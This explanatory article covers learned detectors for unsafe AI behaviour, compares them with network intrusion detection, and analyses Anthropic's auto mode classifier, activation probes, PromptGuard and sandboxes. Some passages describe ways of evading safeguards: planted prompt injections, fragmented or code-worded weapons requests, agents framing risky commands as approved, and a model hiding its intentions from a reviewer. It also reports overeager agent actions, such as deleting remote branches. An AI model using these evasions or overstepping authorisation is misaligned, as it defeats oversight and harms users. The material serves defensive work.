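# Learned detectors for unsafe AI behaviour: error costs, interpretable alerts and adaptive adversaries

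## What these detectors do, and what network intrusion detection taught

Learned detectors for unsafe AI behaviour are programs that score what an AI system reads, writes or does, and flag the cases that look unsafe. Some are small classifiers trained on labelled examples, and others are language models that follow written instructions. Developers use them to withhold harmful answers, stop AI agents (language models that act through software tools) from doing damage, and choose which cases a person should review. Since the late 1980s, computer security engineers have tried to get software to recognise intruders, and much of what they learned about errors also applies to these detectors.

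### One command, four possible outcomes

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, runs commands on a programmer's own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in a code repository, and it can be local (on the user's machine) or remote (on a server the team shares). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

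This is an overeager action, meaning a harmful step that an agent takes towards the user's goal but that goes beyond what the user authorised. In auto mode, a second language model, Anthropic's classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and allows or blocks each risky command before it runs. It is meant to block this deletion because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone.

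Most detectors give each case a numerical score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen. Auto mode's classifier outputs yes or no, so the wording of its instructions sets its threshold. The prompt for its quick first pass includes the instruction to "err on the side of blocking". In both kinds of detector, a more cautious setting catches more unsafe actions but also blocks more safe ones.

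Each decision has one of four outcomes: the detector flags an unsafe action, misses an unsafe action, allows a safe action, or raises a false alarm on a safe action. Anthropic reports that the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees, and let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The company doesn't report how common unsafe actions are, so the table below assumes one in a thousand.

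| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Safe actions | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that the detector flags, here 400 of 99,900. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it fails to flag, here 17 of 100. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 100 of 100,000. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 83 of 483, or about 17%. At this base rate, about five out of six flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only one safe case in 250. If unsafe cases were ten times as common, the same error rates would give a precision of about 68%.

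### Signatures and profiles

Network defenders have dealt with this arithmetic for decades. A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack. There are two classic ways to build one.

Signature detection, which the intrusion literature also calls misuse detection, matches activity against exact descriptions of known attacks. The best-known example is Snort, an open-source system whose signatures are called Snort rules. An analyst studies a newly discovered vulnerability, works out what an attacker must send to trigger it, and writes a rule that looks for that. A rule can find the vulnerable parameter inside a web request and scan only that parameter. According to Stultz (2024), in *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine*, well-written rules produce few or no false positives. But a new attack goes undetected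 until somebody captures the exploit and writes, tests and ships a rule, which takes days or weeks according to Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026).

An anomaly detector learns a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it needs no description of the attack. Dorothy Denning introduced the idea in 1987 with IDES, a system that profiled each user of a computer by measures such as login frequency, password failures, session length and resource use. An intruder on a stolen account would presumably behave differently from its owner. The method works only if attacks differ from normal use in the features the system measures.

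A profile of normal activity could in principle expose an attack that nobody has seen before, so researchers tried neural networks, clustering, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and many other methods. But in *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) pointed out that people were running Snort in practice. They found hardly any learned intrusion detectors in real deployments, even though machine learning was succeeding in translation, text recognition and product recommendation. They asked whether intrusion detection might be harder than it looked.

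### Why learning struggled with intrusions

They first point out that those successes are all classification tasks, which learning does well. A spam filter, for example, learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then decides which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal traffic and must treat everything else as hostile.

This is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not covered by the positive examples as negative. Sommer and Paxson say this can work if the model is very precise or if mistakes do little harm. Neither condition holds in a network, because the examples of normal traffic never cover all normal traffic. A new application, a misconfigured printer or a researcher moving an unusually large file falls outside the profile, just as an attack does. Machine learning finds things similar to its training examples,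 so it is poorly suited to anomaly detection, which looks for things unlike them.

Several features of the domain make this worse. Errors have serious consequences. A shopper can ignore a bad product recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed attack can lead to the loss of an organisation's data. Training data are scarce because real attacks are rare and few organisations will share recordings of their traffic. There is also a semantic gap between what a detector measures and what its operator needs to know. An operator alerted that a session is statistically unusual still does not know whether anyone is doing harm.

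The fourth difficulty is the variety of the traffic itself. Sommer and Paxson reproduced a well-known set of plots of Ethernet traffic from August 1989, with packet counts at five time scales from a hundredth of a second to a hundred seconds. The plots look much alike at every scale, whereas independent bursts would smooth out over longer intervals. An engineer therefore cannot get a stable baseline just by averaging for longer. The last difficulty is evaluation. Researchers lacked good recordings of real attacks in real traffic, so they relied on a few ageing public test sets from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and from the KDD Cup, a data-mining contest. Sommer and Paxson also listed the risk that attackers would learn to evade the detector.

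Learned intrusion detectors may still work. If this argument is right, they should do well on narrow tasks with examples of both classes and disappoint elsewhere. The sixteen years of experience since then are a fair test of that prediction.

### What has happened since 2010

*SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security, reports that the subject was still a minority interest at the Black Hat conference in August 2014, but that by the RSA trade conference in February 2016 most vendors claimed to use machine learning in their products. These were marketing claims, and *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Networking* (2017) still found few practical applications in operational networks. It gave the same five reasons for this and added that operators may already have simpler tools that work just as well.

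In 2020 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gave the 2010 paper its Test of Time award. Sommer said in a press release that the challenges for anomaly detection "remain largely the same today". The release came from Corelight (2020), a network-monitoring company that he and Paxson helped to found, so he was not a neutral judge. But *Mind the Gap* (2020) supported his view by restating the 2010 challenges. It also pointed to a similar gap in malware detection, where detectors missed far more malware outside the laboratory, partly because the proportion of malware in the world differed from that in the test data.

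In March 2024, Snort's developers at Cisco released SnortML, a learned detector that runs within Snort, the system Sommer and Paxson had presented as the alternative to machine learning. Its first model is a neural network that reads the parameters of a web request and estimates the probability that they contain an exploit. If the probability is high enough, SnortML raises an alert, which the operator can set to block the traffic. Stultz presented SnortML as progress against attacks that don't have a signature yet, and described these as attacks "like those we had seen before" but aimed at other applications or parameters. Sommer and Paxson had said that machine learning was good at finding such similarities to past examples.

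The rest of the design also fits their argument. According to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML*, Cisco trains the models on both malicious and benign traffic, so they are classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. They run alongside the signature engines and have a narrow target. According to Cisco's *SnortML*, the first version looked only for SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in a web form, and a later release added the injection of operating-system commands. Cisco turns the rule on by default only in its Maximum Detection policy. Learned detection has thus become a standard component of a mainstream product, but in a supporting role.

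In a broader attempt, *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) paired Suricata, another signature-based engine, with a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. The forest performed strongly on its benchmark, even after the removal of exact duplicates that could have leaked from training data into test data. On live laboratory traffic, however, it raised almost no alerts, and Suricata made most of the useful detections. One system in one laboratory is limited evidence, but the failure is what we would expect from the 2010 argument.

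The most thorough explanation of why benchmarks so regularly overstate the performance of these detectors is *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which checked 30 papers from the leading security conferences against ten common mistakes. Every paper contained at least three. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of them at least in part, and more than half reported only laboratory tests. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the papers' authors, and 92% of the 49 who replied agreed that laboratory-only testing is frequent in the field.

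In one experiment, Arp and colleagues compared an intrusion detector called Kitsune with a simple rule, using a two-hour recording of a small network during an infection by the Mirai botnet. Kitsune computes 115 features for every packet and is built from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal input and do badly on anything unfamiliar. The simple rule counts the packets in a ten-second window and flags the window if the count falls outside the usual range. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the counting rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The staged infection was so conspicuous in the traffic that the recording could not show whether the neural networks were worth using, and Arp and colleagues do not conclude that counting packets would catch Mirai in the wild.

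Classifiers trained on examples of both classes can also go wrong, and this matters more for AI developers, who mostly build classifiers. A classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, and its builder may not know what that is. Arp and colleagues trained DREBIN, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. One of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless was the web address of the Google Play store, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from. When both kinds of app came from Google Play, the share of malware it caught fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

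The 2010 argument has held up well for anomaly detection in open networks. It was not an argument against machine learning in general, and the products that succeeded mostly met its conditions.

### The same problem with a transcript to read

Developers of AI systems start with better data than network operators did. A network sensor captures packets, which are often encrypted. The developer of an AI agent can record its whole trajectory, meaning every step in a task, including tool calls and their results. Whoever runs the model can also read its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and train an activation probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input instead of the text.

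Examples of attacks are also easier to get, because a developer can have a model write them. This helps, though DREBIN is a reason for caution. Anthropic tested its classifier on 1,000 generated attempts to smuggle data out, many of them obfuscated. The classifier missed 5.7% of the generated attempts and 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of behaviour, so the gap does not measure how unrealistic the generated cases are. But it suggests that a good result on generated attacks is weak evidence that a classifier will catch the subtle, well-meant mistakes an agent makes at work.

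Auto mode also relies on the closed-world assumption. Its instructions treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, much as an anomaly detector specifies what is allowed and treats the rest as forbidden. Sommer and Paxson had said this can work where mistakes do little harm, and Anthropic has reduced the harm from false alarms, though not from misses. A false alarm typically leads to one retry rather than an analyst's investigation, because the agent receives a refusal, reconsiders and usually finds another way.

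That difference probably explains much of why these detectors have reached everyday use so much faster than learned intrusion detection did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several of its plans began to run in auto mode by default on August 14, 2026. The company had compared the classifier with human reviewers in a study with 1,053 paid testers, where one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the developer's own figures, and the testers worked in a staged environment with none of their own code at risk, but the results are a reminder that the alternative to an imperfect detector is often a tired person who approves the command.

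Detecting unsafe AI behaviour is harder than detecting network intrusions in two ways. The first is that the material varies more. Network protocols restrict what a well-formed packet can contain, but a user can phrase a request, and an agent can carry it out, in endlessly many ways, and the same words can be safe or unsafe depending on context. Anthropic gives the example of pushing code to a repository, which is routine if the repository belongs to the team but a leak if it is public. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to permission. A language model evidently has enough general knowledge to recognise that a deletion is destructive without a signature for it, which Snort could not do, but general knowledge cannot determine whether a particular user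 wanted a particular deletion.

The other difficulty is that the monitored system can adapt. Human intruders have always adjusted to the detectors they faced, but the networks they attacked did not. An AI agent can write persuasively, and might describe a risky command as something the user had already approved. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input, so that they cannot influence its decision. The agent also learns of each refusal and may try again. Each refusal therefore comes with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision back to a person.

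## Defining what to catch and choosing a detector

Before building a detector, a developer has to decide what counts as unsafe, how much harm a missed case would cause and who might try to evade the detector. The developer should also ask whether a fixed rule or a sandbox would work better. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, regardless of how the program behaves.

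### Decisions to make first

The definition of "unsafe" has to be exact enough for people to label examples with it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built detectors to flag people seeking help with cyberattacks. A request for instructions on carrying out an SQL injection counts as an attack. A question about how intruders exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach does not, although it uses much the same vocabulary. Security experts selected and labelled examples of both. Without the harmless lookalikes, which the paper calls hard negatives, a detector would probably learn to flag the shared vocabulary.

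The developer must also choose whether the detector judges a single message, a question with its answer, one command, or a whole trajectory. Some conversations in the Gemini test data start innocently and turn malicious over several turns, so a detector that judges each message alone could miss the attack.

The harm from a miss depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A bad edit to a file under version control takes a few minutes to reverse, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon. Developers can include such judgements in how they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts at 50, the miss rate at 5, and the false positive rate on hard negatives at 2. Ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so even a low false positive rate on them affects many people. The weight of 50 therefore need not mean that the team considers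 one false alarm worse than one missed attack.

The likely adversary determines which text the detector can trust. For a classifier that guards against weapons questions, the likely adversary is the user, who may rephrase a request until it gets through. The user of a coding agent normally wants the detector to succeed, and the user's messages are the best evidence of what the agent is allowed to do.

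A fixed rule is the better choice when the developer can state exactly what to forbid, such as pushing to the main branch. A rule against deleting anything the user would want to keep would not work well, because no pattern in the command shows what the user wants.

### Why a narrow target helps

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to get the scores of safe and unsafe cases further apart. Narrowing the definition of what to catch often does this, because the unsafe cases then resemble each other more, fewer safe cases look like them, and the people labelling examples disagree less.

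A narrower definition of what to catch can greatly reduce the share of unsafe cases a detector misses. Suppose the scores of safe cases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of unsafe cases follow the same curve shifted up by 2. A threshold that flags 1% of safe cases then misses 63% of unsafe ones. If a narrower definition increases the shift to 4, a threshold that still flags 1% of safe cases misses only 5% of unsafe ones.

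*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Anthropic trains to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These requests are a narrow target. A chemistry student's question may resemble one, but most of what people ask an assistant does not. "Unsafe agent behaviour" is a broader target that includes deleting a shared database, posting a password in public and switching off a security log. These actions have little in common that a classifier could learn, and some are fine if the user asked for them.

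*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes on another broad target, conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The probes achieved an average AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data that differed from their training examples. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In the bell-curve model, a shift of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, and a detector with that shift missed most unsafe cases when limited to flagging 1% of safe ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but an AUROC around this level suits a detector that selects cases for closer inspection, which is the use the paper recommends.

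Meta's experience with PromptGuard suggests how much a detector can gain from a narrower target. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptGuard as part of a set of open-source detectors for AI agents. It is a classifier for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. For the second version, Meta limited the target to explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of English-language attacks it caught rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta also enlarged the training data, changed the training objective and fixed a weakness in how the model split up text, so the gain can't be attributed to narrowing alone.

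A narrow detector also leaves more cases for other safeguards to catch. For example, an attacker can redirect an agent with a polite, ordinary-looking instruction that contains no jailbreak phrasing, and Meta relies on a different detector for that. Developers usually have to split a broad target into several narrower ones.

### The main kinds of detector

The table compares five kinds of detector. Most working systems use more than one.

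| Detector | What it reads | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Commands, code patterns, file paths, network addresses | Almost nothing | Misses whatever the rule's author did not describe |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | A prompt, an answer or both | A pass through a small or medium model | Relies on accidental features of its training examples |
| Activation probe | The activations of the model it guards | Almost nothing extra | Breaks down on text unlike its training data, such as very long prompts |
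| Prompted language-model monitor | Text, together with a written policy | A pass through a large model, sometimes with reasoning | Misjudges context, or accepts a misleading argument |
| Anomaly detector on trajectories | The sequence of an agent's steps | Usually low | Flags unusual but harmless work, and misses harm that looks routine |

LlamaFirewall includes both kinds of text-based learned detector, as well as fixed rules. Its rule-based part, CodeShield, searches the code an agent writes for known insecure patterns in eight programming languages. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies a database query from a popular web post. The post is well meant, so a jailbreak detector would find nothing, but the query is open to SQL injection. CodeShield recognises the pattern and rejects the code, and the agent tries again.

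PromptGuard 2 is a fine-tuned classifier with 86 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of current language models. It takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a data-centre graphics processor, and a smaller version takes 19. The third part, AlignmentCheck, is a prompted monitor, in which a larger language model reads the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has abandoned the user's goal. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production but described AlignmentCheck as experimental.

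Kramár and colleagues compared probes with prompted monitors on the same cyberattack data. With errors weighted as described above, the error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, 2.64% for the probe they selected for further study, and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. It missed more of the attacks that developed over several turns than Flash did (26% against 14%), but fewer of the requests disguised with known jailbreaks (2.4% against 8.7%). Google has since deployed probes for this purpose in Gemini.

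Building a probe requires access to a model's activations, so a company that uses a model through somebody else's service needs a detector that reads text instead. Activations also differ between models, so a developer generally has to train a new probe for each one.

Neither LlamaFirewall nor the Gemini system uses anomaly detection. A profile of usual tool calls, files and network connections might work for an agent with a fixed routine. An agent that processes invoices, for example, has no obvious reason to open a command line. For a general coding agent, Sommer and Paxson's objections to anomaly detection in networks seem to apply fully, because every new task differs from the last. Overeager actions are a particular problem because they may look statistically normal. Anthropic describes them as looking like reasonable problem-solving taken too far.

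### How an activation probe computes a score

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. For every token it processes, a language model computes a long list of activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is called a logit, and a sigmoid function turns it into an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

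$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of -4 gives 0.018.

One odd token can produce a high logit in a harmless text. To stop such a spike from triggering a flag, Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over the last $M$ tokens during training:

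$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Averaging a probe's logits over consecutive tokens makes it respond to sustained evidence. Suppose five tokens in a row have logits of -4, -4, 6, -4 and -4. The third token alone scores 0.998, which would exceed almost any threshold, but the average logit is -2, which scores only 0.12. Five consecutive logits of 3 average 3 and score 0.95, even though each is lower than the 6 in the first example. Anthropic's probe used a window of 16 tokens in training.

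When the probe is running, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number and mixes in a fraction of each new logit. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe with a fraction of one half. At that setting, a single logit of 6 after a long run of -4s raises the average to 1 and the score to 0.73, so a spike could still cause a flag. A smaller fraction would suppress the spike but make the probe respond more slowly to real harm.

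The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe scores every token. A harmful exchange often starts with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that text as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's training error in proportion to $\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmful get the most weight, and the harmless opening gets little. The weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms in safe exchanges, which suits a system where one flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

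A probe that averages over text needs to do so over short stretches. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe averaging over the entire prompt missed 99% of attacks placed among large amounts of code, because a short request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but a longer text is more likely to contain a stray high score. One probe of that type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe computes weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts, although its developers had trained it only on short text.

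Probes add little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. On a collection of weapons-related jailbreaks, Anthropic's probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

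### Judging an answer together with its question

Anthropic's earlier weapons safeguards used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found ways to get past both. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking software and told the model to reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in code words, for example by referring to chemical reagents as food flavourings. A classifier that read only the answer lacked the information needed to decode them.

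An exchange classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, along with the preceding conversation. The prompt helps the classifier interpret code words, and the answer often reveals a question that was hard to spot in the prompt. Anthropic's first version cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair, mainly because a larger model had to check the output. In red-teaming, where people are paid to attack a system, testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as they had with the earlier pair. They found only two in the new system, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

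More context helped here because a coded answer has no clear meaning without its question. An agent's command to delete a database, by contrast, has the same effect whatever the agent writes about it, and Anthropic chose to give auto mode's classifier less context.

### Auto mode as a worked design

Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. The classifier should block the action whatever the cause, so it doesn't need to identify which one applies. Anthropic tuned the classifier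 for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and most actions never reach the classifier. In the first tier, the agent can use tools that change nothing, such as file search, and run commands the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as permission for every Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, are in the third tier and go to the classifier.

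The classifier's instructions break a broad target into narrower ones. More than twenty block rules cover irreversible destruction and leaks, weakened security, contact with untrusted systems, and actions that bypass review or affect other people, followed by a short list of exceptions. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces some of these rules, which read like legal drafting. For example, the agent may install software packages the project already lists as requirements, provided it has not changed the list during the session. After applying the block rules and exceptions, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action.

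Other instructions stop the agent from disguising its actions. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to assess what the script does. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier trusts the shared repositories the user had connected when the session began, but not one the agent adds later. The agent therefore can't extend its own permissions by changing what counts as trusted.

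The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, as described earlier. It also removes the results that tools return, because attackers can plant instructions in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask the agent to send the passwords.

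This choice prevents the classifier from seeing where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic tested two alternatives on its test set of overeager actions. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made performance worse. Keeping only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions users had plainly requested. The test set is small, so these comparisons are only a rough guide.

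After outside testers found successful attacks, Anthropic restored some of the classifier's context, but without the agent's commentary. The classifier's input now includes whether a repository is public and, before commands that could discard unsaved work, the repository's current state.

The agent still reads every tool result, so an attacker can influence it through those results. A separate probe screens them first and adds a warning if one looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. When an agent assigns work to a second agent, its instructions appear where the user's messages would normally be, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier on the assignment before the second agent starts, and again on the second agent's actions before it hands back the results.

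OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about inputs for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up. Such a reviewer could trace the job number to its source, but it could also receive an attacker's text.

Auto mode started in March 2026 as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advised people to keep using it in isolated environments. It became the default on some plans in August. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, with some exceptions such as organisations with a health-privacy configuration. Unattended runs start in manual mode by default. The classifier now uses Claude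 Sonnet 5 by default, and if Anthropic's server is reviewing an action but fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. The documentation still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

### The case for rules and sandboxes

Willison objected in March that a defence against prompt injection shouldn't depend on AI, because a language model's decisions are not deterministic. He pointed to the exception for listed software packages. If a project does not fix the exact version of each package, it may install whatever was released most recently, whether by the package's maintainers or by someone who has broken into their account. An attack of this kind involving LiteLLM, a package for connecting to language models, had happened that same morning. Willison wanted a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict access to files and network connections.

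By August Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one command after another, but he still doubted that it could stop a determined attacker. He imagined a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command starts a second package, which steals the user's data. This looks like routine setup to a classifier. A sandbox that blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses could prevent the theft without having to detect it.

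Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure, which classifiers reduce, from the damage it could do, which sandboxes limit. For example, credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic explains that the sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with open network access could send out private keys, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

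Sandboxes can't judge intent. A developer who wants an agent to push code to the team's server has to let it connect to that server, and the connection may also allow it to delete branches. Sandboxes also need configuring for each new tool, and people who tire of this often loosen the sandbox until it is useless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

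OpenAI's design relies first on a sandbox and uses a learned detector only to review actions that would cross its boundary. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends widening the boundary with a narrow rule, such as one that permits a specific test command, instead of making the reviewer more lenient.

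Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, goes further and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. His system runs the agent in a separate process that can only propose actions. A validator decides most cases with fixed rules, uses a classifier for some of the rest, and turns to a language model last. The system also saves a copy of anything it is about to destroy. Fokou tested it by sending harmful tool calls directly to the validator, which blocked 277 of 280 with no false alarms. He wrote both the system and the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who had studied it. But bypassing the agent avoids a common flaw in testing, which is to credit a safeguard with stopping attacks that the agent would have refused anyway.

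Claude Code can also combine the two approaches. Its sandbox works alongside auto mode, and a user's deny rules take effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Auto mode also has "hard deny" rules against sending private data outside, which apply even if the user asks for it. These rules can still fail, because they depend on the classifier recognising that a command would send private data outside.

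Putting the sandbox first leaves a gap, because OpenAI's reviewer examines an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

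## Measuring how often the detector errs

A detector's error rate depends on the test cases as well as the detector, so the same detector will miss more if the cases are harder. Published tests of Anthropic's auto mode have found miss rates from 5.7% to 81%, and they could all be correct. Anyone using such a figure needs to know where the cases came from and who labelled them. Network security researchers learned this slowly from their first large public test data.

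### The DARPA and KDD data

In 1998 and again in 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared DARPA-funded intrusion detectors. Because recordings of real traffic would have exposed private messages and sensitive details of real intrusions, the laboratory generated traffic for a fictional Air Force base and added attacks to it. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by laboratory staff Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes both the traffic and the attacks as realistic.

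McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, searched the public record for evidence of this and found little. The laboratory had apparently compared its traffic with real traffic on features such as the words in emails and how often people used various Unix programs. As far as McHugh could tell, it had never checked whether detectors raised as many false alarms on the generated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry many odd packets from badly written software, and some of the resulting floods are indistinguishable from attacks. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had considered including them.

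The simulated base also had very little network traffic. On the busiest of four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged about 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged ten times that. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, an operator on a real network would receive far more each day than in the test.

The laboratory used 114 attacks in which an ordinary user takes full control of a machine but only 64 probes, in which an intruder looks for weaknesses, although probes were by far the most common hostile activity reported at the time. An overall detection rate therefore reflected a mix of attacks that real networks were unlikely to face.

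Most of the attacks also hit the same few machines. On the test list, 45 attacks targeted one computer and 28 targeted another, while most of the simulated computers were at most probed. A developer could have reduced false alarms by setting the detector to ignore the rest of the network. McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this, but a learned detector can pick up such a shortcut in training without anyone intending it, as the malware detector DREBIN did when it learned to recognise apps from Google Play.

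The 1999 KDD Cup used a dataset that condensed the DARPA recordings into a table of features for machine learning. Sommer and Paxson pointed out in 2010 that this table inherited the recordings' faults and had artefacts of its own. Researchers were still testing detectors on these attacks, which were by then more than ten years old. One reason, which McHugh had identified in 2000, was that the DARPA recordings were then the only substantial data for comparing detectors on the same cases.

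### The same faults in current benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2026 often contain a much larger share of unsafe cases than a detector would meet in use. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) describes a detector for web requests in which one user tries to reach another user's records. It caught every such request in a controlled benchmark but flagged 33.65% of legitimate ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsafe cases caught, was 56.63%. These figures imply that about 18% of the requests in the benchmark were unauthorised and that the detector's precision was about 39%. If only one request in a thousand were unauthorised, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.3%.

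A benchmark can also hide one kind of error completely. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested guards that check, just before an agent's action takes effect, whether the situation has changed since the agent last looked. Suppose an agent is about to put a data snapshot into use. The action is still safe if somebody has updated an audit record in the meantime, but not if the snapshot has failed validation. Both changes raise the snapshot's version number.

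Zheng and colleagues paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In their scripted tests on a real database, three kinds of guard let no unsafe action through, so a benchmark made up only of harmful changes would have given all three a perfect score. But the guards differed on actions that a harmless change had left safe. The guard that reacted to any change anywhere blocked all of these actions, the one that compared version numbers blocked 80%, and the one that checked the safety conditions blocked none.

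The best-performing guard had been tested on conditions its rules covered. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those rules, the guard missed all five. Their simulator also can't be used to estimate the base rate of unsafe results. With no guard, 41.7% of decisions by models that always acted led to an unsafe result, because the researchers had designed the scenarios to produce such conflicts.

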